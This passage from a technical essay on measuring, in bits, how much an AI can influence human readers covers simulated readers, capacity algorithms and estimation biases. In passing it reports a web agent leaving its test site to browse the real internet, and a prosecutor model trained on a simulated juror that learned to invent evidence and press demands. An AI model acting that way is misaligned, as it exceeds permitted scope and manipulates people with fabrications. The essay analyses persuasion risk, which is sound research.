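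Another problem is that simulated readers can react strongly to small changes in wording that barely affect people. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, half the participants saw a statement in favor of each topic, and half saw its opposite. After people read the comments on universal basic income, their support fell by 0.43 points with one wording and 0.36 with the other. With Gemini 3 Flash as the simulated reader, support fell by 0.54 points when the statement favored a basic income, but by only 0.05 when it opposed one. If the AI could choose between these two wordings, an estimate based on the simulator would overstate its influence over people.

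With other wording effects, simulated readers respond too little. Zhang and Ma tested whether digital twins reproduced 16 psychological effects that appeared in the answers of the people they copied. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11. One of the 16 effects was *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. When the twins were asked how many African countries there are, the anchors had almost no effect. Three of the models gave the correct number, 54, in at least 93% of cases. An AI could influence human estimates by choosing which number to mention first, but a capacity computed with these twins would be close to zero.

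Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on the *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with the option already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new one. The classic version was probably in the model's training data. If so, a simulator that passes tests based on well-known studies could still respond wrongly to a new message.

### Telling people apart

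Peng and colleagues' mega-study is the broadest test of whether digital twins capture individual people. In 19 preregistered studies, 1,784 people and their twins answered the same new questions on topics such as politics, privacy, hiring and news. The average correlation between people's scores and their twins' scores across 164 outcomes was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the differences between people.

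| Information given to the model | Average correlation with the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.197 | 0.748 |
| Demographics only | 0.145 | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.080 | 0.734 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.001 | 0.629 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale. The twins look much better by this measure than by correlation, but random answers already score 0.629. The 500 answers add almost no accuracy beyond demographics alone.

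Earlier studies were more favorable. Peng and colleagues describe one that used two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. Its twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey. The study also reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by giving the typical answer to each question, whereas predicting which of two people is more likely to give a particular answer requires information about how they differ.

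The weak correlation doesn't necessarily matter for an AI that knows nothing about its readers, because its capacity depends only on the average response to each message. But the twins' averages were also off, by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. The researchers estimate that this is about as inaccurate as the average from a sample of only 10 people. The error cancels out when the analyst subtracts one average from another, provided it is the same after every message. Otherwise, it can be about as large as the effect of Velez and colleagues' open conversation.

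For an AI that does know its readers, the weak correlation matters more. In the second population of diners, most of the capacity came from knowing which fifth would follow advice. A simulation that can't separate those diners from the rest misses that capacity. Similarly, Pohl and colleagues found that people disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, while each model ranked them much the same way whichever person it simulated. A model like that would understate the benefit of choosing a different argument for each reader.

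Simulations can also show differences between people that don't exist. On average, the answers of Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to those of demographic personas than to those of the people they copied. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, the belief changes simulated by two of the models depended on how agreeable the person was, and those simulated by GPT-5.2 depended on ethnicity and education. None of these traits clearly predicted belief changes in real people. An AI that tailored its messages to such traits would appear to gain influence in the simulation but might gain little in reality, as in the British trial of tailored arguments that Simon describes.

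So we can't tell from the mega-study whether a capacity estimate based on digital twins would be too high or too low. That depends on whether the real differences the twins miss affect the estimate more than the false ones they add.

### Customers who are too cooperative

In most of the tests so far, simulated readers give a rating or make a choice. They can also hold conversations, and developers often use them to test customer-service agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on tau-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop. The people and the simulators played the same customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with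 most of the general-purpose models than with people.

Differences in the conversations may explain this. Real customers often wrote short messages and left out details, so the agent had to ask for them. Of people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. Simulated customers tended to provide names, order numbers and dates all at once. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators more often suggested another approach.

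The cooperativeness of simulated users would also affect a measurement of influence, although a success rate doesn't measure capacity, because the agent is trying to do what the customer asked. Suppose an AI tries to bring about one of two outcomes, chosen by a coin toss, and failure always produces the other one. A success rate of 63.6% gives a capacity of 0.054 bit, and one of 77.8% gives 0.236 bit, more than four times as much. If an AI's influence depends on people answering its questions and following its instructions, cooperative simulators are likely to make that influence look too high. For other kinds of influence, such as changing a political opinion, the tau-bench results don't show whether simulators would make it look too high or too low.

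The agent succeeded less often with four of the simulators, all fine-tuned to imitate users or other people, than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following the task instructions, not to greater realism. An estimate of capacity made with one of these models could be too low simply because the simulated customer loses track of the conversation.

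More capable models have not reliably simulated people better. On Zhou and colleagues' index of similarity to real users, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside the GPT models, models with higher general ability did not reliably score higher. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash had a much smaller average error than GPT-5.2, although larger models within a family usually did better than smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none clearly improved on GPT-4.1. Vivalt's forecasts tended to improve with more capable models, but forecasting a study's average result is a different task from answering as one of its participants.

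Better instructions aren't an easy solution either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new persona prompt for GPT-5 mini based on the differences they had found, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from those with real customers.

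## Computing a capacity from the fitted model

Trials, behavioral models and simulated readers all produce a table with the probability of each outcome after each message. To compute a capacity from this table, an analyst has to find the mix of messages that carries the most information. With two messages, an even split is usually close enough. For longer lists, the standard method is the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972.

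### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm starts by giving every message the same weight p(x), then repeats three steps:

1. Average the rows of the table, using the current weights, to get the overall probability of each outcome: q(y) = Σ p(x) P(y | x).
2. For each message, calculate how far its row is from that average: D(x) = Σ P(y | x) log₂[P(y | x) / q(y)].
3. Multiply each message's weight by 2^D(x), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

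D(x) is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between a message's row and the average row. It is zero for a message that leaves the outcome probabilities at their average, so weight shifts from such messages to those with larger D(x). The average of D(x), weighted by p(x), is the mutual information.

Suppose the restaurant AI can also send a third message, which describes both restaurants without recommending either. Readers who get it choose A half the time. With equal weights, the average row is 50/50. Each recommendation has a divergence of 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.119 bit, and the neutral description has a divergence of zero. Step 3 therefore multiplies the weight of each recommendation by 1.086 and the weight of the description by 1. After rescaling, the description has lost a little weight:

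| Iterations | Recommend A | Recommend B | Describe both | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.315 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.298 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.281 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.180 | 0.097 |
| 50 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.008 | 0.118 |

The weights approach an even split between the two recommendations, and the mutual information approaches 0.119 bit, the same capacity as without the third message.

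*Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) gives the test for the best mix of messages: every message in use has a divergence equal to the capacity, and no unused message has a higher one. Until the algorithm reaches that mix, the mutual information is below the capacity and the largest divergence is at or above it, so the capacity lies between the two. In the example, they start at 0.079 and 0.119 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran the algorithm on random tables until the gap between the two was about a hundred-millionth of a bit.

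Such a strict tolerance is sensible for persuasion, where effects can be tiny. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (Pinto and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a common rule that stops the algorithm once no message's weight grows by more than a factor of 2^*a* in one iteration, which guarantees a result within *a* bits of the capacity. Suppose the two recommendations moved readers only to 50.5% and 49.5%. A tolerance of 0.001 bit would stop the algorithm at the first iteration, with almost a third of the weight still on the neutral description, and the estimate would be a third too low. Reducing that weight to 1% would take about 78,000 iterations, which a computer can run almost instantly for a table this small.

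*Intrinsic Capacity* (2017) proves that dropping a message doesn't reduce the capacity if the message's row is a mixture of other rows. For a yes-or-no outcome, that leaves only the message that makes "yes" most likely and the one that makes it least likely. A million arguments for and against a policy therefore have the same capacity as just the strongest argument on each side. *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* (2012) shows that the best mix of messages never gives any one message more than about 63% of the weight.

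Ratings on a continuous scale allow a shortcut. Shah and colleagues treat an agent's effects as small and linear, and both its actions and the noise as bell curves. With one outcome, the capacity is then

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N),

where S is the variance that the agent's choices produce in the outcome and N is the variance of the noise. If an AI's messages spread readers' expected ratings with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and individual ratings scatter by 25 points around them, the capacity is 0.047 bit. Two messages 13 points apart produce the same spread, and the earlier formula gave them 0.049 bit. The formula needs a limit on S, because without one the capacity is infinite. For a robot the limit could be motor power, but for an AI that writes text it has to come from trials of how far messages can move people.

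### Too many possible texts

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs a row of the channel matrix for every possible message. If an AI can write 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ possible texts, nearly all of them nonsense. Computation becomes difficult with far fewer messages. Pinto and Ribeiro ran the algorithm on graphics processors for a channel that randomly deletes bits, and reached inputs 31 bits long, up from the previous record of 28. There are about two billion inputs of that length, but each is shorter than four letters of ordinary computer text.

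They could also calculate every probability in their table from a formula. For human readers, someone has to measure or model each row, and a trial needs about 20,000 readers per message to detect a one-point effect. An analyst who instead collected free text from a chatbot would rarely see the same message twice. With one reader per row, every message would appear to determine its outcome completely.

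One way around this is to settle for a finite list of candidate messages. In *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification*, Egger, Bitar and colleagues (2024) analyze the obvious procedure: send each message equally often, fill in the table with the observed frequencies, and calculate that table's capacity. Testing the messages equally often makes sense because any row could turn out to matter. The analyst still has to optimize the message weights when calculating capacity, since an even mix could carry much less information than the best one.

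Egger and colleagues also prove a limit on the error, but it is too loose for most persuasion trials. With two messages, a yes-or-no outcome and 40,000 readers, their 95% guarantee allows an error of more than half a bit in either direction, even though the capacity can't exceed 1 bit. The guarantee has to hold for every possible table, and the typical error is much smaller. However, noise in the frequencies tends to push the estimate up.

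For a yes-or-no outcome, the list also has to include the strongest text in each direction. Otherwise the result is only a lower bound, as in any trial.

Another option is *grouping by meaning*, which treats all texts that make the same point as one message. This loses nothing if the texts in a group have the same effect. But suppose half the texts recommending A lead 70% of readers to choose it, while the other half have no effect and leave readers split 50/50, and likewise for B. The grouped rows are then 60/40 and 40/60, which gives 0.029 bit, about a quarter of what the AI could achieve with the effective wordings. Grouping can only lower the computed capacity, so an analyst should try several wordings within each group before relying on it.

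### Matching messages with outcomes

A learned estimator avoids the table altogether. *InfoNCE*, one of the most common, turns the measurement into a matching game. The analyst gives a neural network one message and K outcomes. One outcome really followed the message, and the others come from randomly chosen cases. The network gives each outcome a score f(x, y) for how well it fits the message, and training raises the score of the true match relative to the rest. If y₁ is the true outcome, the estimate is the average over many games of

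log₂ [ e^f(x,y₁) / ( (e^f(x,y₁) + … + e^f(x,y_K)) / K ) ].

If the message doesn't help the network pick out the true outcome, the network does best by scoring all outcomes equally, which gives an estimate of 0 bits. The true outcome's term also appears in the sum in the denominator, so the fraction is at most K and the estimate is at most log₂ K bits. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this upper bound and shows that the best achievable estimate approaches the true mutual information as K grows.

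In the original restaurant example, a perfect network with K = 2 would estimate 0.059 bit, half the true mutual information of 0.119. With K = 256 it would estimate 0.118. The estimate at K = 256 has a ceiling of 8 bits, far more than a yes-or-no vote can carry. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) likewise dismisses the ceiling in a physics application that involves only a few bits of information. The ceiling would matter for an AI that asks people to type one of 512 code words, because the estimate would stop at 8 bits when the true figure is 9.

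*Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) attributes much of InfoNCE's success to its estimates varying less from sample to sample than those of competing estimators. But InfoNCE is guaranteed not to exceed the true information, apart from sampling error, only if the comparison outcomes are independent. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that without independence, the result can be above or below the true value. An analyst who drew several comparison outcomes from the same reader's conversation would break this condition.

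InfoNCE also estimates information only for the mix of messages in the data. To estimate a capacity, the analyst would still have to vary the mix and look for the one that yields the most information.

### EELMA

Song and colleagues built InfoNCE into *EELMA*, a program that estimates effective empowerment, the realized information described earlier, from text records of what an AI agent did. Their definition is

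E = average over s_t of I(a_t ; s* | s_t),

where s_t is the current state, a_t is the agent's action and s* is a randomly chosen later state. The chance of choosing a state falls by a factor γ with each further step into the future. With γ = 0.9, the chosen state is nine steps ahead on average.

EELMA first converts each text into a short list of numbers, using a language model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It then plays two matching games with 256 outcomes each. In one, the network picks out the true later observation given only the current one. In the other, it also knows the agent's action. The estimate is the average difference between the scores that the two games give to the true later observation:

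Ê = average of [f(o_t, a_t, o*) − f(o_t, o*)],

where o_t and o* are the texts describing the current and later states. If knowing the action doesn't help predict what happens later, the difference should be close to zero.

Each game gives a lower bound on information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Song and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect training or too few comparison samples can bias their estimate. In one test, the estimate for failed login attempts was −0.094 bits, although true mutual information can't be negative.

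They validated EELMA on two games in which they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a small board and pushes boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between rods. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculations was 0.80 to 0.94, so EELMA ranked situations well by how much influence they gave the agent. But rank correlation ignores scale, and EELMA's averages were less accurate. In Gridworld, its average was 0.149 bit, compared with 0.134 bit from the direct calculation. In the Tower of Hanoi, its average was 0.223 bit, compared with 0.295 bit.

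The researchers paraphrased the state descriptions to test whether EELMA could recognize the same state in different words. In Gridworld, its average estimate barely changed, while the estimate from direct counting fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bit because that method treated every new description as a new state. In the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA did as well with paraphrases as without them by one measure of error, but in a separate comparison its average estimate fell to 0.025 bit, less than a tenth of the correct value. The researchers suggest that complex states may need more careful paraphrasing or a better-adapted language model. A reader's beliefs are probably harder to recognize from text than the positions of four disks.

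They also applied EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of real websites. In three of the four types of site, models with higher effective empowerment tended to perform better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, online shopping, showed no such relationship. On the Reddit tasks, one model had a high estimate partly because it left the test site and browsed the real internet in 40% of its attempts.

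On tau-bench, the customer-service test, larger models had higher effective empowerment with airline customers. With retail customers the order reversed, because small models made many different invalid requests and got many different error messages. Those requests affected what happened next, so they counted as influence. Someone studying persuasion would need to choose the outcome carefully so that a reader's different ways of saying "I don't understand" don't count as influence.

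The tau-bench estimates probably depend on a model of a human. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a language model plays the customer in the benchmark, and argues that such customers are unreliable stand-ins for people. Song and colleagues don't mention replacing that model. If they kept it, any influence on customers in their results is influence on simulated customers, which Zhou and colleagues found to be more cooperative than real ones. The estimates also combine the customer's replies with the airline's or shop's software responses, so they don't show how much of the influence was over the customer.

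### Actual behavior and capacity

A capacity calculation maximizes information over possible mixes of messages, including the mix an AI actually uses. The information under the AI's actual behavior therefore can't exceed the capacity, although a noisy estimate of that information can. It can also be far below the capacity. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, an agent's effective empowerment in Gridworld fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bit, even though the capacity hadn't changed because the board and its rules were the same.

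Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a simulation. They generated 50,000 random tables with eight actions and five outcomes, and assumed an agent that pursued each outcome equally often and always took the best action for it. The agent's behavior carried 0.497 bit on average, which is 85% of the average capacity of 0.585 bit.

This agent did well because it had five different goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an agent needs at most log₂ N bits to pursue N goals, however large its capacity. If an AI has two goals and always pursues each in the same way, its records cannot show more than 1 bit of influence, even if it could steer readers among a hundred outcomes. A low figure from a chatbot's logs is therefore weak evidence that its capacity is low. An analyst can get an estimate closer to the capacity by randomly assigning the AI a different goal for each reader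 and measuring how much the outcomes reveal about the assigned goal.

### Conversations with feedback

In a conversation, the AI can read each reply before it writes the next message. A *closed-loop* capacity accounts for this by letting every message depend on what has happened so far. An *open-loop* capacity is computed as if the AI fixed all its messages in advance.

Suppose half of all diners care only about price and half only about quality. The AI has four arguments: A is cheaper, B is cheaper, A is better, and B is better. Diners always follow an argument that addresses what they care about, and otherwise choose at random. If the AI picks its argument in advance, it chooses the wrong subject for half the diners on average, and its capacity is 0.5 bit. If it first asks each diner what matters to them and they answer honestly, it can always choose an argument that works, and its capacity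 is 1 bit.

Ordinary mutual information overstates the AI's influence here. If the AI asks first and then picks either restaurant equally often, its arguments carry 2 bits of information about the diner's answer and choice together, although a choice between two restaurants can carry at most 1 bit. The other bit went from the diner to the AI, because the argument shows whether the diner said "price" or "quality".

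*Directed information* removes that bit by counting only what flows forward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it to define a person's closed-loop empowerment when a robot also affects what happens. With the AI as the agent and the reader as the environment, their definition becomes

C = max Σ_t I(X₁, …, X_t ; S_t | S₀, …, S_(t−1)),

where X_t is the AI's message at turn t and S_t is the reader's state after it. Each term measures how much the messages so far reveal about the reader's new state, beyond what the earlier states already showed. The maximum is over every rule for choosing the next message from the messages and states so far. For the diners, the opening question contributes 0 bits because it is always the same, and the argument contributes 1.

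Over T turns with M possible messages, the closed-loop capacity is at most T log₂ M bits. Finding the capacity can be difficult because there are so many possible rules for choosing messages. With ten messages, ten possible replies and three turns, a rule must specify the first message, a message after each of the ten replies, and a message after each of the 100 pairs of replies. That is 111 choices with ten options each, so there are 10¹¹¹ possible rules. *Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information* (2010) adapts the algorithm to channels with feedback, which avoids trying the rules one by one.

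The calculation is easier if the reader's current state contains everything relevant about the past. The analyst can then start at the last turn and work backward. If V_t(s) is the most information the AI can still convey from turn t onward to a reader in state s, then

V_t(s) = max over p(x) of [ I(X ; S′ | s) + Σ p(x) P(s′ | s, x) V_(t+1)(s′) ],

where S′ is the reader's next state and the sum runs over all messages and next states. The probabilities P(s′ | s, x) are the transitions that panel data can supply. The second term gives the AI credit for leaving readers in a state where later messages will have more effect, as good advice did in the earlier trust example.

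Both the definition and the recursion assume that the AI sees the reader's state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same assumption for every participant in their model. A real chatbot sees only what people write, and they may hide their doubts or not mention that they have stopped paying attention. A calculation that assumes the AI sees those things will overestimate its capacity.

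## Errors that make the AI look more influential than it is

Assuming that an AI can see its readers' hidden doubts makes its capacity look too high. Several other errors have the same effect, and one of them occurs even when every estimated probability is right on average.

### Sampling noise

A *plug-in estimate* is a capacity computed as if the estimated response probabilities were the true ones. Noise in the probabilities makes this estimate too high on average because capacity is a *convex* function of the response table, which means that the capacity of the average of two tables is never higher than the average of their capacities.

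To prove this, take two tables, W₁ and W₂, and any mix of messages. For each reader, a weighted coin Z decides which table applies, picking W₁ with probability λ. An observer who can't see the coin faces the average table, W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂. Seeing the coin can only help the observer work out the message, so

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = 0 + λI₁ + (1 − λ)I₂,

where I₁ and I₂ are the mutual information under each table. I(X;Z) is zero because the coin is independent of the message. Since I₁ and I₂ can't exceed the capacities of their tables, I(X;Y) ≤ λC(W₁) + (1 − λ)C(W₂). This holds for every mix of messages, including the best one for W, so C(W) ≤ λC(W₁) + (1 − λ)C(W₂).

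*Jensen's inequality* extends the result from two tables to any random table. If Ŵ is a noisy estimate that equals the true table W on average, then

E[C(Ŵ)] ≥ C(E[Ŵ]) = C(W).

The error can be large. Suppose an analyst tries 100 messages on 20 people each, and half of the people say yes whatever they read. The true capacity is zero, but by chance the most successful message will typically get 15 or 16 yeses and the least successful 4 or 5. With a yes-or-no outcome, the estimated capacity depends only on these two messages. Yes rates of 75% and 25% give 0.19 bit, and rates of 80% and 20% give 0.28 bit. Averaged over all possible results of such a trial, the estimate is about 0.23 bit, nearly twice the real capacity of the restaurant AI.

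The usual correction removes little of this. According to *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015), an entropy estimated from N observations with R possible outcomes is too low by about (R − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Applying this to both entropies in the formula for mutual information, with M equally common messages, makes the information too high by about

(M − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

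For the 100 messages, the formula gives only 0.036 bit because it assumes a fixed mix of messages. Most of the 0.23 bit appears when the capacity calculation moves all the weight to the luckiest and unluckiest messages.

The formula also gives a larger error when the outcome has more categories. If an analyst tests two messages on 500 readers each and sorts their replies into 50 types, noise alone adds about 0.035 bit to the estimated influence, compared with 0.0007 for a yes-or-no answer. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2015), in *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy*, explain that the plug-in estimate of entropy needs many more observations than there are categories.

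When a message has few readers, some replies may never occur, and the plug-in table then treats them as impossible. Liu, Zhang and Poor (2024) avoid a similar problem in *PAC Learnability for Reliable Communication over Discrete Memoryless Channels* by adding imaginary observations of every combination of input and output. Adding ten imaginary yeses and ten imaginary noes to each of the 100 messages would reduce the estimate from 0.23 to about 0.055 bit, but it would also shrink the estimates of any real effects.

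An analyst can detect the problem by shuffling the data so that each outcome is paired with a randomly chosen message. Any capacity still measured after shuffling comes from noise. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* did this with recordings from brain cells, and the measured information stayed above zero. The researchers counted a cell as informative only if its unshuffled figure exceeded the highest of 100 shuffled ones.

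Another symptom is an estimate that falls as the sample grows. *First-principles prediction of the information processing capacity of a simple genetic circuit* (2020) uses this pattern to correct a capacity estimate. It recalculates the capacity from parts of the data, plots the results against 1 divided by the sample size, and extends the line to zero, which corresponds to an infinite sample. In the example with 100 messages, discarding half the readers raises the estimate from 0.23 to about 0.48 bit, and extending a line through these two points gives a value close to the correct one, zero.

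Subtracting the estimate from shuffled data is simpler but can remove too much, because the upward bias is larger when the true information is low, and shuffled data contain no true information. In simulations of a related measurement, *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* found that with enough data, extrapolation usually left the joint information slightly too high and subtraction left it slightly too low. The two results together therefore give an approximate range.

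### Searching for the model's mistakes

A capacity calculation looks for the messages that lead to the most different outcomes. If a model overrates some messages and underrates others, the search will tend to pick the overrated ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth zero and someone estimates each with an unbiased error that has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

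More messages make the problem worse. Suppose again that no message has any effect and half of all readers say yes, but the model's predicted rates are off by independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points:

| Number of messages | Average computed capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

A trial with 100 readers per message would also have errors this large, but recruiting more readers would reduce them. Running a simulated reader more often won't reduce its errors.

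The search also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the real effects of 1,000 messages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so do the model's errors. The message with the highest predicted effect will seem about 9.2 points better than average, but its real advantage will be about 4.6 points. The best message in the set, which the model probably ranked lower, will have a real advantage of about 6.5 points.

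Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the errors in such a case. The chosen message achieves 4.6 points less than predicted, which they call the *selective* winner's curse. That prediction is 2.7 points above what the best message achieves, which is the *global* winner's curse. The 1.9-point difference between the two is *regret*, the loss from choosing the wrong message.

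The relevant figure depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the same thing happens with the messages that work in the opposite direction, the model predicts a capacity of 0.024 bit, while the message set's real capacity is 0.012 bit. An AI that used the model to choose its two messages would convey only 0.006 bit.

In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the best method depended on how much the options differed. When they differed a lot, the uncorrected estimate did best. When they were nearly equal, *cross-fitting*, which uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to measure its effect, gave the least biased estimates. Cross-fitting is a sensible choice for persuasive messages on the same side of an issue, since these may often be nearly equal. But both parts of the data must come from people, because two sets of answers from the same simulated reader contain the same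 mistakes.

Training an AI to persuade a simulated reader is a more powerful search than choosing from a list. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did this with criminal cases heard in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played a juror, who began with a 10% belief in conviction and reported a new figure after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that figure plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

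After 100 training steps, the average increase in the juror's belief had grown from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.9. The prosecutor went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six, and made more direct demands, such as "I urge you to update your belief". If we treat the juror's belief as the probability of a vote to convict, and assume the AI argues half the time and stays silent the other half, training raised the estimate of the AI's influence from 0.21 to 0.64 bit.

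Wei and colleagues ran these tests only on a simulated juror, so the results don't show how much of the gain would carry over to people. Invented evidence might well convince a real juror who couldn't check it. But a demand to update one's belief seems more likely to work on a language model whose task is to report a number than on a person. Simulated readers that respond strongly to bare repetition would be even easier to exploit through this kind of training.

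Some of what an AI learns from simulated readers does work on people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a model to write product descriptions that appealed to a simulated audience, then asked people to compare them with the untrained model's descriptions. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The steering policy that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a network also kept most of its effect when used on people, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with a predicted 76.4%.

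An analyst should suspect this error if the capacity keeps rising during the search, especially if the messages it selects become stranger or lose their effect on a different model. The way the software treats uncertainty can also inflate the estimate. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes a method that deliberately assigns the highest possible empowerment to the situations its model is most uncertain about. This encourages a robot to explore, but in a study of persuasion it would assign the most influence to messages nobody has tested.

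### Readers who vary too little

The formula for ratings divides the gap between two messages (D) by the standard deviation of the ratings (σ). A model with too small a σ therefore overstates the information, unless its D is too small as well:

| | Gap (D) | Standard deviation (σ) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 25 | 0.0072 |
| Model with half the spread | 5 | 12.5 | 0.029 |
| Model with half the spread and half the gap | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.0072 |

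The converse also holds. Salge and colleagues point out that uncertainty in a model of the world lowers the empowerment computed from it.

Simulated readers' answers often vary too little, as Peng and colleagues found with their digital twins. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System* (2025) found the same pattern for trust in health care, where the twins' answers clustered near the middle of the scale.

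An analyst can also remove variation by accident. If a simulated reader answers each question ten times and the analyst averages the answers before calculating σ, the variance from randomness between runs falls by 90%. If that randomness was the only source of variation, the estimate becomes ten times too high. Another mistake is to measure σ right after people read a message and then use it for a decision they will make weeks later. News, conversations and changes of mood will add variation in the meantime, and the message's effect may also fade.

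The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, so a model that gets the spread wrong also gets the average wrong. Peng and colleagues saw signs that digital twins give socially desirable answers more often than people do. Suppose 70% of people say they would help a stranger, but 95% of simulated readers do. If the choice between two messages changes each share by 2 percentage points, that choice carries more than four times as many bits about the answer in the simulation. In practice, the simulated share might change less, because so few simulated readers are left to persuade.

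Plotting human and simulated answers side by side can reveal that the simulated ones vary too little. In the health care study, the twins' answers formed taller and narrower peaks than the human answers. The comparison has to use the same message and the same kind of reader, because a varied set of messages or personas can hide how little the model's answers vary after any single message.

### Stated beliefs in place of actions

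It is easier to ask people what they believe than to find out what they do. If a message X affects an action A only by changing a belief B, the action can't carry more information about the message than the belief does. This is an example of the *data processing inequality*:

I(X;B) = I(X;B,A) = I(X;A) + I(X;B|A) ≥ I(X;A).

The first step holds because an observer who already knows the belief learns nothing more about the message from the action. The last step holds because I(X;B|A) can't be negative.

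A message's effect on belief can be much larger than its effect on action. Suppose 60% of readers believe that a charity is effective after one message and 40% believe it after another. If 30% of believers and 10% of everyone else donate, the donation rates are 22% and 18%. The choice of message then carries 0.029 bit about belief but only 0.0018 bit about donations. An analyst who used the belief figure for donations would overstate the AI's influence on donations 16-fold.

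However, a message can also prompt people to act on a belief they already have. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which AI models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and signed. The AI's attempts at persuasion increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

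In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. If an AI chose the persuasive and neutral conversations equally often, the signatures would provide at least 0.028 bit of information about its choice, about seven times as much as the roughly 0.004 bit from the ratings of support.

This doesn't contradict the inequality, which applies to everything a reader believes. A rating of support for a petition may not capture a belief that signing is quick, for example, or a feeling that now is the time to sign. Effects on attitudes appeared mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while effects on signing appeared mainly among those who did. The effect on stated attitudes is therefore an upper limit on the effect on actions only if those attitudes capture every way a message can lead to action.

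Effects on support may also be a poor guide to which messages get people to sign. The correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the true correlations could be quite different. Still, giving people information about the issue was the best strategy in earlier research on attitudes, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others increased it by 23.7 points.

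People can also report a belief they don't hold. After an AI argues for a policy, some participants may guess that the researcher hopes they will agree, and say that they do. Suppose nobody changes their mind, half of participants support the policy, and 10% give whatever answer the AI argued for. Reported support is then 55% after arguments in favor and 45% after arguments against, which gives an estimate of 0.0072 bit even though the AI had no influence on beliefs.

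Participants may say they agree with the AI because they think the researcher wants them to. A control group that chats about a neutral topic such as travel doesn't correct for this, because that chat doesn't suggest which answer the researcher wants. A researcher can check for it better by asking about the policy later, in a survey that appears unrelated. If the effect disappears there, the participants may have been trying to please, although real persuasion can also fade with time. Measuring an action that takes effort also helps, but some people might sign a petition to please a researcher. Paid participants also read messages that many people would ignore, so an analyst still has to adjust for how many people would read them outside the study.

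### Readers who learn to resist

A model fitted to people who don't suspect persuasion can overstate an AI's influence over people who do. Three trials from 2026 measured how much difference it makes when people know about an attempt to persuade them.

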